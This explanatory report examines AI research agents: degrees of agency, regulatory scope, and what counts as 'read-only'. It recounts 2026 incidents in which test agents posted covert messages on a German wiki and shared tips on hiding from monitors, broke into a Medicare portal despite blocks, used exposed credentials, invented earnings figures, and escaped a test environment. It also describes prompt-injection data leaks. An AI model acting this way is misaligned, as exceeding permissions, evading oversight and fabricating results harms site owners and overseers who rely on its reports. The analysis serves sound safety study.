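Adding the four grades is misleading because they are ranks, and a step up in generality may not be worth as much as a step up in efficacy. Case (c) would total 13 and case (e) 14, the same as a Waymo self-driving car, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate 4, 4, 4 and 2. Yet a system that emails an economist clearly doesn't need the same precautions as a car.

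Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grades as an "agentic profile" rather than adding them up, and they connect each dimension to a different practical problem. More autonomy calls for closer monitoring, and more efficacy for stronger safety measures. Greater goal complexity makes it harder to check whether a system is doing what people want, and generality affects whether rules for one field are enough.

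We can also compare some profiles without any weights. System $x$ has at least as much agency as system $y$ if

$$x_k \ge y_k \quad \text{for every dimension } k$$

By this rule, (e) ranks above (c) and (d), which rank above (a) and (b). The rule doesn't rank (e) against the Waymo car, because the car scores higher on efficacy and lower on generality. That seems right, since neither is obviously more of an agent overall. The dimensions happen to rise together across the five ways of answering the ferry question, so ranking those doesn't require combining the dimensions into a single score.

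### Where a rule needs a line

A regulator can't require approval for systems that are "fairly agentic", because developers need to be able to tell whether a law or safety rule covers a particular system. Critics can fairly say that developers can't tell this from a profile with four numbers.

The law can still limit something that varies by degree, as it does with driving speed. The Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for driving automation has six levels, and an important line falls between level 2, where the driver must stay engaged, and level 3, where the car can handle all the driving under certain conditions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites this scale as evidence that regulation can be based on graded levels. It adopts Feng and colleagues' levels for AI agents and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

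Feng and colleagues suggest an autonomy certificate, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A significant change would require renewing the certificate. If a developer gave the system in (c) an email tool, the user's role might stay the same, but the old certificate would no longer apply.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical proposal, sets a minimum for agency and allows degrees above it. Under this proposal, a system is an agent if it has five elements: standing intent, situated perception, appraisal of significance, constrained selection among actions, and feedback with revision. The paper calls this minimum "a floor, not a score". But it allows the elements to be partial, so a judge still has to decide how partial an element can be and still count.

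The agent indexes show how a loose description can become a more exact one. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) covered systems that had a combination of Chan and colleagues' characteristics "to some significant degree". For the next edition, Staufer and colleagues required all of the following:

- autonomy of at least L2;
- the ability to make at least three tool calls autonomously and reliably while pursuing a high-level goal;
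- write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools;
- the ability to handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A system must pass every condition, so nobody has to add up the dimensions. Cases (a) and (b) fail on tool calls. Case (c) easily passes that condition, but it fails on write access if the model can only search and open pages. Case (d) also fails on write access if the model can only read the user's accounts. Case (e) probably passes, since sending an email is a form of writing. These are conditions for entering an index of 30 prominent products, and Staufer and colleagues say they aren't proposing a new definition of agency. The index also assesses whole products, so ChatGPT can qualify through its other tools even if a particular research run wouldn't.

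According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the EU's AI Act deliberately does not define "agent". It covers AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs, including content, can influence physical or virtual environments. All five cases seem to fit that description, so the Act can apply to a research product without anyone having to decide whether it is an agent. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents challenge a law built around models and systems as separate technical objects.

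NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) comes closest to drawing an official US line between agents and other AI systems. NIST, the government's standards institute, asked for evidence about systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It generally excluded chatbots, as well as systems that retrieve documents before answering but aren't set up to act autonomously. This definition is more precise than "agentic", but it only sets the scope of a consultation and imposes no duties on developers.

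By NIST's wording, (a) and (b) are out of scope and (e) is very probably in scope, because the economist still has the email after the run ends. Case (c) is set up to act autonomously, so the exclusion for simple retrieval doesn't cover it. Whether it is in scope depends on whether searching and opening web pages can make a persistent change to somebody else's computer.

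## Whether a system can read the web without changing it

Taken literally, NIST's phrase about persistent changes covers nearly every visit to a web page. When a model opens the county budget to look up the ferry's subsidy, the county's server usually logs the time and the address requested, and the entry remains after the run ends. NIST presumably wasn't worried about log entries. But if some changes are too small to matter, somebody has to check which ones, and we can't assume that gathering information is harmless.

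Reading a web page starts with sending a request to someone else's computer, which then does whatever its owner programmed it to do. The assumption that reading changes nothing is therefore more natural for a library book, which a person can read without anyone noticing and which is the same afterwards.

### What an ordinary visit can change

The most obvious effect is extra work for the server. How much this matters depends on how busy the server already is. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where requests arrive at random, a server that can handle $\mu$ requests a second and receives $\lambda$ takes an average of

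$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

seconds to answer each one. If it can handle ten a second and receives five, the average is 0.2 seconds. At nine a second it is 1 second, and at 9.9 it is 10 seconds. Fifty page visits that nobody would notice on a quiet afternoon could therefore slow the site down for everyone on a busy one, and the model usually has no way of telling the difference.

Many small requests can also strain a service. *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026) describes millions of automated requests from agents that the foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, believes OpenAI operated. The agents crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service for searching Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. The foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service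 in May 2026. OpenAI was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia but had not verified a link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

Whatever caused the outage, automated reading costs the foundation money. In 2025 it reported that increased bot activity had raised its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024, and that bots produced 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic. These figures cover all kinds of bots, so we don't know how much came from research runs.

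A query can also reveal private information. Suppose the county official is quietly considering closing the ferry. The model might search for severance pay for ferry crews, the resale value of an old boat, and the rules for ending a public service. A company that received all three queries could guess the plan before the crew heard about it. The model draws on everything in its context when it writes queries, so it may include details the user would not have typed into a search box, such as a patient's name.

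*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a real example. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, linked some agent activity to Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, where a public statistics page showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The requests left the agents' queries about FBI crime data and one person's access key in a log that anyone could read.

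The same requests changed a counter. Anyone who used that statistics page to see what people were reading would have overestimated interest in one piece of campus news. A newspaper that ranks its articles by views, or a researcher who measures public concern about a disease by visits to a page about it, could mistake automated requests for readers. One run adds only a few views. But a popular product may get similar questions from many users, and if its search engine ranks the same pages first each time, the extra views accumulate on those pages.

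Finally, opening a link can itself change something on a website. By convention, websites use one type of request to show a page and another to submit a change, but not every site follows this. For example, some emails contain links that cancel a subscription or accept an invitation as soon as someone opens them. A model with access to an inbox could trigger either action by opening such a link to see where it leads. The model may not be able to predict this, because the link can look like any other.

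Load and inflated counters grow with the number of visits, so a developer can reduce them by limiting how many requests a run may send. This limit helps much less with private queries and links that carry out commands, because a single visit can do the harm.

### A warning from 2021

OpenAI's WebGPT could send queries to a search engine and follow links that already existed on the web. In their 2021 paper, its developers judged the risk from real-world side effects to be very low. But they pointed out that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior once the model discovered it, even if the people who demonstrated the task had never done it. They concluded that developers should have stronger evidence of safety before giving more capable models access to the web,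 even during training.

Five years later, OpenAI agents did edit wikis while working on research questions, though mostly to pass answers to one another rather than to invent sources.

### The German wiki

DseWiki (Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki) is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, though by 2026 hardly anybody did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 20 edits in the previous decade, while Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports about ten in 20 years. On 11 May 2026, automated accounts began adding pages to the site.

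Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found the pages in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorized agent activity. They published a report on 4 September with the Nightingale Collective, which Von Arx leads, and Reuters broke the news. News outlets variously reported that the agents had made more than 15,000 edits, roughly 17,000 posts or about 18,000 messages. They may have been counting slightly different things.

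The researchers worked out the agents' task from the messages. The agents had to find information on the web over several rounds, with much less time from the second round on, according to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. Some received questions that others had already answered. The agents used the wiki to tell each other which questions might come next and, by mid-June, to leave information for others. If OpenAI scored only the answers, an agent short of time would score just as well by copying another agent's answer as by finding a source itself.

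Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that, besides sharing answers, the agents exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

In June the wiki's administrator noticed what looked like spam and began removing it. The researchers estimate that for five days the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, which would have left the wiki with around 1,500 more pages. Nine times, the agents also replaced the front page with their own links and the administrator restored it. Some agents posted under a username almost identical to an administrator's.

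The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down.

### How many sites

Other people started looking for similar messages within hours of the report. The Reuters article *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, by Satter and Seetharaman, reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. DeGraff found traces on at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed ones, and Von Arx's group had credible finds on 23. Everyone Reuters spoke to agreed that the number was above 10, but Reuters couldn't verify each claim.

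Most of the sites were obscure. One was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. On some text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

Investigators mostly linked the sites to one another by matching usernames, strings of text or unusual questions. Some also traced activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers listed at least 14 sites, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* cautioned that nobody had independently confirmed much of the list, and that volunteers hadn't yet traced most of the new sites to any company. The true total could be lower or higher, since some finds may be mistaken and other sites probably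 haven't been found.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. On 1 October, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) described an investigation that the forensics company Asymmetric Security began after reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into government websites. The investigation found that agents had taken data from 55 sites between March and 20 September. Most of the data was public, but the records also showed attempts to create accounts and find exposed configuration files.

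Four days later, the Wikimedia Foundation reported edits to its wikis as well as the heavy traffic. Nearly all the edits were tests in practice areas that ordinary readers don't see, but the foundation considered a few changes to a citation tool potentially malicious. It also found unsuccessful attempts to break into a public note-taking service. Some agents left notes about their tasks on that service, but the foundation found no evidence that agents used its systems to coordinate or that anyone had compromised its data.

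### What OpenAI confirmed

On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had been active on the German wiki and that it hadn't disclosed this publicly. It called the episode misalignment, meaning that a system had failed to follow human intentions, but didn't say when it had found out. Two days later the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, without saying when the report had arrived.

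It is less certain that the agents had permission only to read. The researchers who found the messages thought that OpenAI had probably let the agents scan the web for answers but not post anything. When Reuters reported this on 9 September, OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what happened. If the researchers are right, the agents got around a restriction. But if OpenAI hadn't considered posting, there was no restriction, and the case is weaker evidence about how well read-only permissions work. Either way, Von Arx thought it extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted the agents to coordinate or to post on the open web.

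People also disagree about how serious the episode was. Satter and Seetharaman wrote that the behaviour "falls short of hacking" and in some ways resembled spam. But the researchers had also found attempts to interfere with the German site. According to TVN24's *Agenci AI znów poza kontrolą. Tym razem na niemieckiej stronie*, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered these an attempt at hacking, which OpenAI disputed after reviewing the material. Both descriptions could be right about different parts of the episode, since leaving messages on a wiki that anyone can edit is different from interfering with how the wiki works.

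### Test agents and consumer products

The agents were in training or testing, not part of a consumer product. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes them as models that OpenAI was training on some kind of web research benchmark. Other reports refer to test runs or evaluations.

This limits what we can conclude about deep research in ChatGPT. A consumer product may have different tools and additional safety training. Its users also don't normally give thousands of agents the same questions under time pressure, so leaving an answer for another agent would be much less useful. We can't estimate from the wiki case how often ordinary research runs post something, and it provides no evidence that any have.

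The wiki case is better evidence about training than about products, because a model can affect other people's websites long before anybody buys access to it. According to Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, its operator spent hours cleaning up. That work would have been the same whether the agents belonged to a test or a product. The case also suggests that a developer can't count on a model to only read when posting would help it score better. Developers train consumer models too, so they have reason to check for similar behaviour in products, even though the wiki case didn't involve one.

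### How reading can become sending

On the wiki, the agents posted messages that helped with their own tasks. Prompt injection can make a model send something that serves a stranger instead. During a run, the user's question and the text of web pages are in the same context, and the model has to learn through training to follow instructions from only some of this text. If somebody puts an instruction in a web page or email, the model may wrongly obey it.

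In its 2025 system card, OpenAI describes two ways this could harm a user of deep research. The model might give a wrong answer, such as by recommending a product the attacker wants to sell. Or it might make a web request that contains private information, such as an access key the user included with a question about code. For the model, the request is just another page visit, but whoever runs the website can read what it contains.

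Two permissions that each seem limited to reading can therefore together let a model send information out. To leak a user's emails this way, the model must be able to both read the inbox and open web pages. It can do both in case (d), where it reads the user's accounts as well as public pages. Blocking write actions in the email account doesn't solve this, because the information can leave through the web browser.

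In 2025, the security company Radware found a weakness of this kind in ChatGPT's deep research that could have let attackers steal data from Gmail accounts. The account holders wouldn't have had to click on anything, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Radware's director of threat research said that a company wouldn't have known that information was leaving. OpenAI told Radware that it had patched the flaw on 3 September 2025, and the researchers saw no sign that attackers had used it.

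When OpenAI launched deep research, it had trained the model to resist prompt injection and didn't let it construct or visit arbitrary web addresses, so that the model couldn't put an access key into one. In tests with text, attacks succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time before these measures, depending on the type, and in only one of 985 attempts afterwards. In smaller tests that included images, attacks succeeded between 5% and 19% of the time before the measures and in one of 181 attempts afterwards.

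These are large improvements, but all the attacks in the published results tried to change what the model did or said in its answer, for example by making it advertise a website. The results don't include how often private information left the system. OpenAI also expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker, because instructions left on a page can reach every model that visits it. If $n$ runs read the page and a fraction $p$ of runs follow them, the expected number of successful attacks is $np$, which is ten for 10,000 runs and $p = 0.001$.

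OpenAI has since added an optional setting called Lockdown Mode for people who handle very sensitive information. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that it restricts connections to outside services and limits or turns off features such as live browsing and deep research, to reduce the risk that prompt injection will leak data. OpenAI later patched a flaw in the setting. The setting's design shows that OpenAI treats live browsing as a possible way for data to leak, even when the user only wants to look something up.

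### What "read-only" can still mean

A developer who calls a research system read-only might mean that it only has permission to read, that it is only meant to read, or that its visits change nothing.

Intention is the weakest basis for claiming that a system can read the web without changing it. OpenAI almost certainly didn't intend its agents to fill a German wiki with messages, and a user who asks about a ferry doesn't intend to cancel a newsletter. Intention matters when we decide whom to blame and how much, but it doesn't help us predict what a system will do.

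Permission is more useful, especially when software enforces it. A model that can post may do so even if its instructions forbid it. Software that accepts only searches and page requests prevents the model from sending emails, but it controls only what leaves the developer's machines. The website that receives a request still determines what happens next, and the request may contain private information.

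The defence of text-only research runs is that people don't need to approve actions that change nothing important outside the conversation. Almost every visit to a live website changes something, but the changes are probably unimportant in most ordinary runs. For example, a run that looks up a ferry subsidy leaves a few lines in some server logs. A developer can best check that the changes are unimportant when a system reads stored copies of web pages, but can't guarantee it when the system may open any page on the live web.

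"Read-only" therefore still reasonably describes the permission a developer has given a system, provided that software enforces it, but it isn't a reasonable promise that the system will have no effect on the open web. If the official buys a research tool with read-only access, she can expect it to have no email function, but people might still find out through its use that she is thinking of closing the ferry.

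## Information as an instrumental goal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines when an Australian government website blocked some of its requests. The agent then obtained files that the government hadn't published. Nobody had asked for those files, and they were useful to the agent only because they might lead to the answer. An ordinary page visit can also leave a log entry or inflate a counter, but the model isn't trying to cause those effects. Obtaining the files is harder to dismiss as a by-product.

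Writers on AI safety expected this behaviour long before language models could search the web, because information helps with almost any goal. How far a system will go to get a piece of information should depend on how much that information improves its answer and what resources it takes to get. We can calculate both in a simple case.

### The same information for different goals

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. For example, people usually read bus timetables to get somewhere.

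In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of many designs would try to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their purpose, unless their designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. His best-known example is a robot that only plays chess. Without great care in its design, he wrote, it would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines. Being switched off would stop it from winning games, and more computing power would help it win more of them.

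The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He included many kinds of information among these goals because information, like improvements to an agent's own thinking, leads to better decisions. For example, a system built to save the Port Ellery ferry and one built to close it would both have reason to seek the passenger figures. Bostrom added that a given kind of knowledge may not be useful to every agent.

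The thesis doesn't by itself predict that anyone will break a rule. Most information is available to anyone who asks, and both ferry systems could open the county's budget page. To predict when an agent would break a rule to get a particular fact, we need to know how much that fact is worth to it.

### Good's theorem

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone who can already work out a probability from the evidence at hand should bother to collect more. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good answered that free evidence never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility. A Bayesian here is someone who holds probabilities, revises them correctly on learning something new, and then picks the act with the best expected result.

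Let $U(a)$ be the expected utility of act $a$ on the present evidence, and $U(a \mid e)$ its expected utility after learning $e$. Good's theorem is then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a \mid e) \;\ge\; \max_a U(a)$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects if it decides now. The left-hand side is what it expects if it looks first, averaged over everything it might find. The left-hand side is never smaller, because after looking, the agent can still do what it would have done anyway, and on average that gives exactly the right-hand side. The agent switches to another act only when a finding gives that act a higher expected utility, which raises the average. The two sides are equal when no finding would change the agent's decision.

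The *value of information* is the difference between the two sides, less the cost $c$ of looking:

$$V = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a \mid e) - \max_a U(a) - c$$

When $c$ is zero, $V$ is never negative. When looking costs something, $V$ can be negative, and the agent should then decide without looking.

The theorem holds only if looking doesn't make things worse in some other way, as it would if the ferry crew learned that the county was pricing their severance pay. The agent must also revise its beliefs correctly, which language models don't always do. In one test in *LiveBrowseComp*, models that searched a collection of irrelevant and misleading documents did worse than they had without tools.

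### What a source is worth

Suppose the ferry question has only two possible answers, that the cost per passenger rose or that it fell. Before searching, the model is 70% confident that it rose. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so answering immediately has an expected score of 0.70.

The model can first check an old newspaper report, of a kind that is right 90% of the time. The report will read "rose" with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, and the model will then be about 95% confident in its original guess. The report will read "fell" with probability 0.34, and the model should then change its answer, with about 79% confidence. The best answer matches the report in both cases, so the expected score rises to 0.90. The report is therefore worth 0.20, before any deduction for looking it up.

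A second source, just as reliable and with independent errors, is worth much less. If the newspaper agreed with the initial guess, the second source can't change the answer, because even if it reports "fell", the two sources cancel out and the model is back at 70% for "rose". The second source matters only when the newspaper contradicted the guess and the second source contradicts the newspaper, which happens 9% of the time. The model then returns to "rose", which is right in 6.3% of all cases and wrong in the other 2.7%. The second source therefore raises the probability of a correct answer by $0.063 - 0.027 = 0.036$.

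Now suppose the county's internal accounts are always right, but they are behind a staff login that the model has no permission to use. After the newspaper report, the accounts would raise the expected score from 0.90 to 1, a gain of 0.10. A system that purely maximizes its score will use them unless the expected penalty is larger than that. If the developer detects a fraction $d$ of such visits and subtracts $F$ points for each, the system stays out only when

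$$dF > 0.10$$

If the developer catches one visit in 50, the penalty has to be more than five points, which is five times the value of a right answer, and no penalty is large enough if nobody checks.

The average gain of 0.10 also hides a large difference between the two things the newspaper might have said:

| What the newspaper said | How often | Confidence afterwards | Gain from a second open source | Gain from the barred accounts |
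|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the guess | 66% | 95% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Contradicted the guess | 34% | 79% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Average | | 90% | 0.036 | 0.10 |

An expected penalty slightly above the average gain, such as 0.11, would deter the system from using the accounts when the newspaper agreed with its guess but not when the newspaper contradicted it. If the system then consulted a second permitted source that contradicted the newspaper, its confidence would fall back to 70% and the accounts would be worth 0.30. The incentive to use a barred source is therefore strongest when permitted research has failed to settle the question, which is also when a user would most want the system to report that it couldn't find the answer.

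### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian agent had an ordinary task. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that it was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, and that OpenAI meant it to find published statistics.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. Early on 19 June (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the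 usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

According to OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. It made this change to a government server while looking up a statistic. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

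In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks had clearly been telling the agent "no" and it had found a way around them. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

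OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, and it used an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. TechRadar gives both July and mid-August as the date OpenAI found out, while the tabled documents establish only that it knew by 12 August. OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September.

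Both the Australian government and OpenAI accept the central facts, but accounts of the other Australian sites have changed. Marles initially said the agents' visits to three of them appeared entirely normal, but the timeline in Information Age includes the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI also acknowledged that agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration information and aggregate survey statistics. It later added that a model researching wildfires had worked out details of a New South Wales parks database that weren't meant to be public. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* apparently describes the same case, but reports that agents accessed historical non-public data.

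### The Census Bureau and other US sites

The US cases seem milder, and some were still unresolved when OpenAI disclosed them in late September. According to Gulf News, OpenAI told the Washington Post that an agent had found login details exposed online and used them to access Census Bureau data. The company acknowledged that the agent shouldn't have used the login details and said the data was neither classified nor sensitive.

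Some reports make this sound more innocent. *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg) describes the census data as publicly available and doesn't mention login details. Both accounts could be right, because a site can require a login for data that anyone may see. If so, the agent learned nothing secret but still used someone else's access rights.

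Agents also copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), OpenAI found no use of SEC login details, no access to non-public information and no changes to the regulator's data, but still judged parts of the agents' behaviour inappropriate. The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites* cites a New York Times report that agents had shared the SEC data on an online forum, which may be one reason for that judgement.

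The Education Department case was still under investigation. Outside researchers said agents had tried and failed to break into the department's site to get data from its civil rights office. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this, and the department said it had found no sign of any effect on its website or databases. The research company Transluce also found suspicious agent activity on sites linked to the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but couldn't establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

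OpenAI said most of the activity it had reviewed so far involved "routine research tasks", such as opening public web pages to answer questions. In CNA's *OpenAI's models accessed US government websites*, a spokesperson said models often use government sites as authoritative sources of public information. This is reassuring about most of the activity, but an agent can behave unexpectedly while doing a routine task. The question about skin medicines was routine, and a developer reading it would have had no reason to expect the agent to end up among a government's internal files.

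### OpenAI's reporting framework

When the German wiki case became public, it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the EU code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category.

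The framework OpenAI published on 16 September is meant to cover such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. Employees who think an incident should be public, but whose colleagues overrule them, can take it to senior leadership.

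The weak point is that the slowest track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties, and legal or security obligations can delay the details further. The Medicare breach would probably have been on that track. Counting from 12 August, the two shorter deadlines would have fallen on 20 and 28 August, well before OpenAI contacted Services Australia. The owner of an affected website may also need a separate warning, so they can fix something before the incident is published. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations. According to The News International, OpenAI leaned toward notifying them when a model's activity exposed a possible vulnerability, even if it was unclear whether the information was meant to be public.

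In one of the six incidents that OpenAI published with the framework, a model's task required earnings data that it couldn't retrieve. The model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and finally made the figures up. Inventing figures would be pointless if the goal were information for its own sake, so the goal seems to have been an acceptable answer, even one with false figures.

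### Why an agent might go past a refusal

One explanation is that the model reasons instrumentally during the run. It works out that it needs a figure, finds that the permitted route has failed, and chooses another because it leads to the figure. The order of events in the Medicare case fits this explanation, since the agent moved to a second agency after failing at the first. But any persistent search would produce much the same order, so the order alone is weak evidence.

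Another is habit. When training rewards only the final answer, a model can come to behave as if it had calculated the value of a barred source without ever doing so. In the ferry example, runs that use the county's accounts score 0.10 more on average than runs that stop at the newspaper, so training will gradually favour using the accounts. After enough rounds, the model may try to get into barred sources even when they contain nothing useful.

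There is some direct evidence for habit. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* suggests that the agents were still pursuing the assigned task after escaping the test environment. OpenAI's investigators found that the models became more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses as training went on. The lessons in OpenAI's technical report include that reward hacking, or scoring well in ways the developer didn't intend, is a common problem in training and evaluations, and that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. However, a cybersecurity test rewards finding weaknesses much more directly than a question about skin medicines does.

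The agent may also have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. A model that finds login details on a public page might treat them as public too. People make similar mistakes, and OpenAI sometimes couldn't tell whether a site's owner had meant certain information to be public. This explanation fits the Census Bureau case fairly well, but it is less convincing for Medicare if Albanese was right that the agent kept running into blocks.

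Another of OpenAI's six incidents is hard to attribute to an unclear rule. Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services so other agents could retrieve it, although their instructions allowed only local files. Even this isn't conclusive, because models can lose track of instructions as the context grows.

These explanations can all be true of the same run. Training may reward a model for reasoning about alternative routes, and the model may reason about them with a poor grasp of the rules. But outcome-only reward probably explains the most, because inventing earnings figures and searching for access keys could each earn a good score if nobody checked. A misunderstanding about permission might explain the search for keys, but it can't explain the invented figures.

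### What evidence would separate the explanations

The written reasoning in OpenAI's records is the most obvious place to look. If the Medicare agent wrote that the portal had refused it access and that it would find another way in, we could largely rule out a misunderstanding. We would learn less from not finding such a remark, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always include what drove its choice. Agents on the German wiki also exchanged tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, so agents may not be entirely candid in the reasoning they write.

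Experiments would be better evidence. A developer could build a private copy of a statistics site, put the answer behind a barrier, and run the same model many times while changing one condition. This is similar to the test Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents, which checks whether a system changes its behaviour when its actions have different consequences. The explanations predict different results:

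| What the developer changes or compares | If the model reasons its way there | If it is a trained habit | If it misunderstands the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions state clearly that the source is off limits | Continues when it expects no penalty | Often continues | Stops |
| The model learns that the source can't contain the answer | Stops | Often tries anyway | Stops |
| Versions from early and late in training | More crossings as planning improves | More crossings where earlier ones earned reward | Fewer crossings as the model gets better at reading rules |

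The empty-source condition is especially helpful for separating reasoning from habit. The barred source can't change the answer, so a model that tries to access it anyway isn't acting on the value of the information. The results might still be mixed, since a clear instruction could weaken a habit without removing it.

Developers could also collect this kind of evidence during normal testing. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (The Straits Times, 2026) that tests should examine how agents carry out a task as well as whether they complete it. If a test recorded only whether the agent found the spending figure, the Medicare agent would pass with a correct number no matter how it obtained the number.

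### How strong the tendency is

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that convergence is weaker than Bostrom claimed. He asks what a rational agent would probably do if we picked its desires at random. He finds that such agents lean toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires, and give them more choices later. But he finds no general bias toward the other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, such as improving oneself or acquiring resources.

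Such a bias can be real but modest. Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes. One choice leads straight to the first outcome, while another lets the agent pick later between the other two. If we draw the agent's desires at random, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so two agents in three will keep their options open and one in three will go straight for the first outcome. That difference is too small to reliably predict what a particular agent will do.

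Good's theorem shows that free information never hurts an ideal agent, whatever the agent wants. This doesn't establish the stronger claim, because harmless information can still be worthless. For most imaginable goals, for example, the file list of an Australian statistics portal wouldn't change any decision.

Gallow's argument matters less for research systems, because their goals aren't random. Developers train them to give correct answers, which mainly requires information. We can expect a model rewarded for finding facts to seek information, whether or not nearly all agents do. The Medicare breach is therefore poor evidence for the general thesis, since it involved a system trained for one of the goals that most obviously require information.

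Another reason to doubt that systems will keep going is that each search takes time and computing. Suppose that is equivalent to losing 0.04 points. The second open source in the ferry example adds only 0.036 on average, so a system that had to decide in advance would skip it. A system that could decide later would use it only after a contradiction, when it adds about 0.11. Getting past a barrier usually takes more steps than opening a page, so stopping will often be rational even for a system that gives no weight to the rules.

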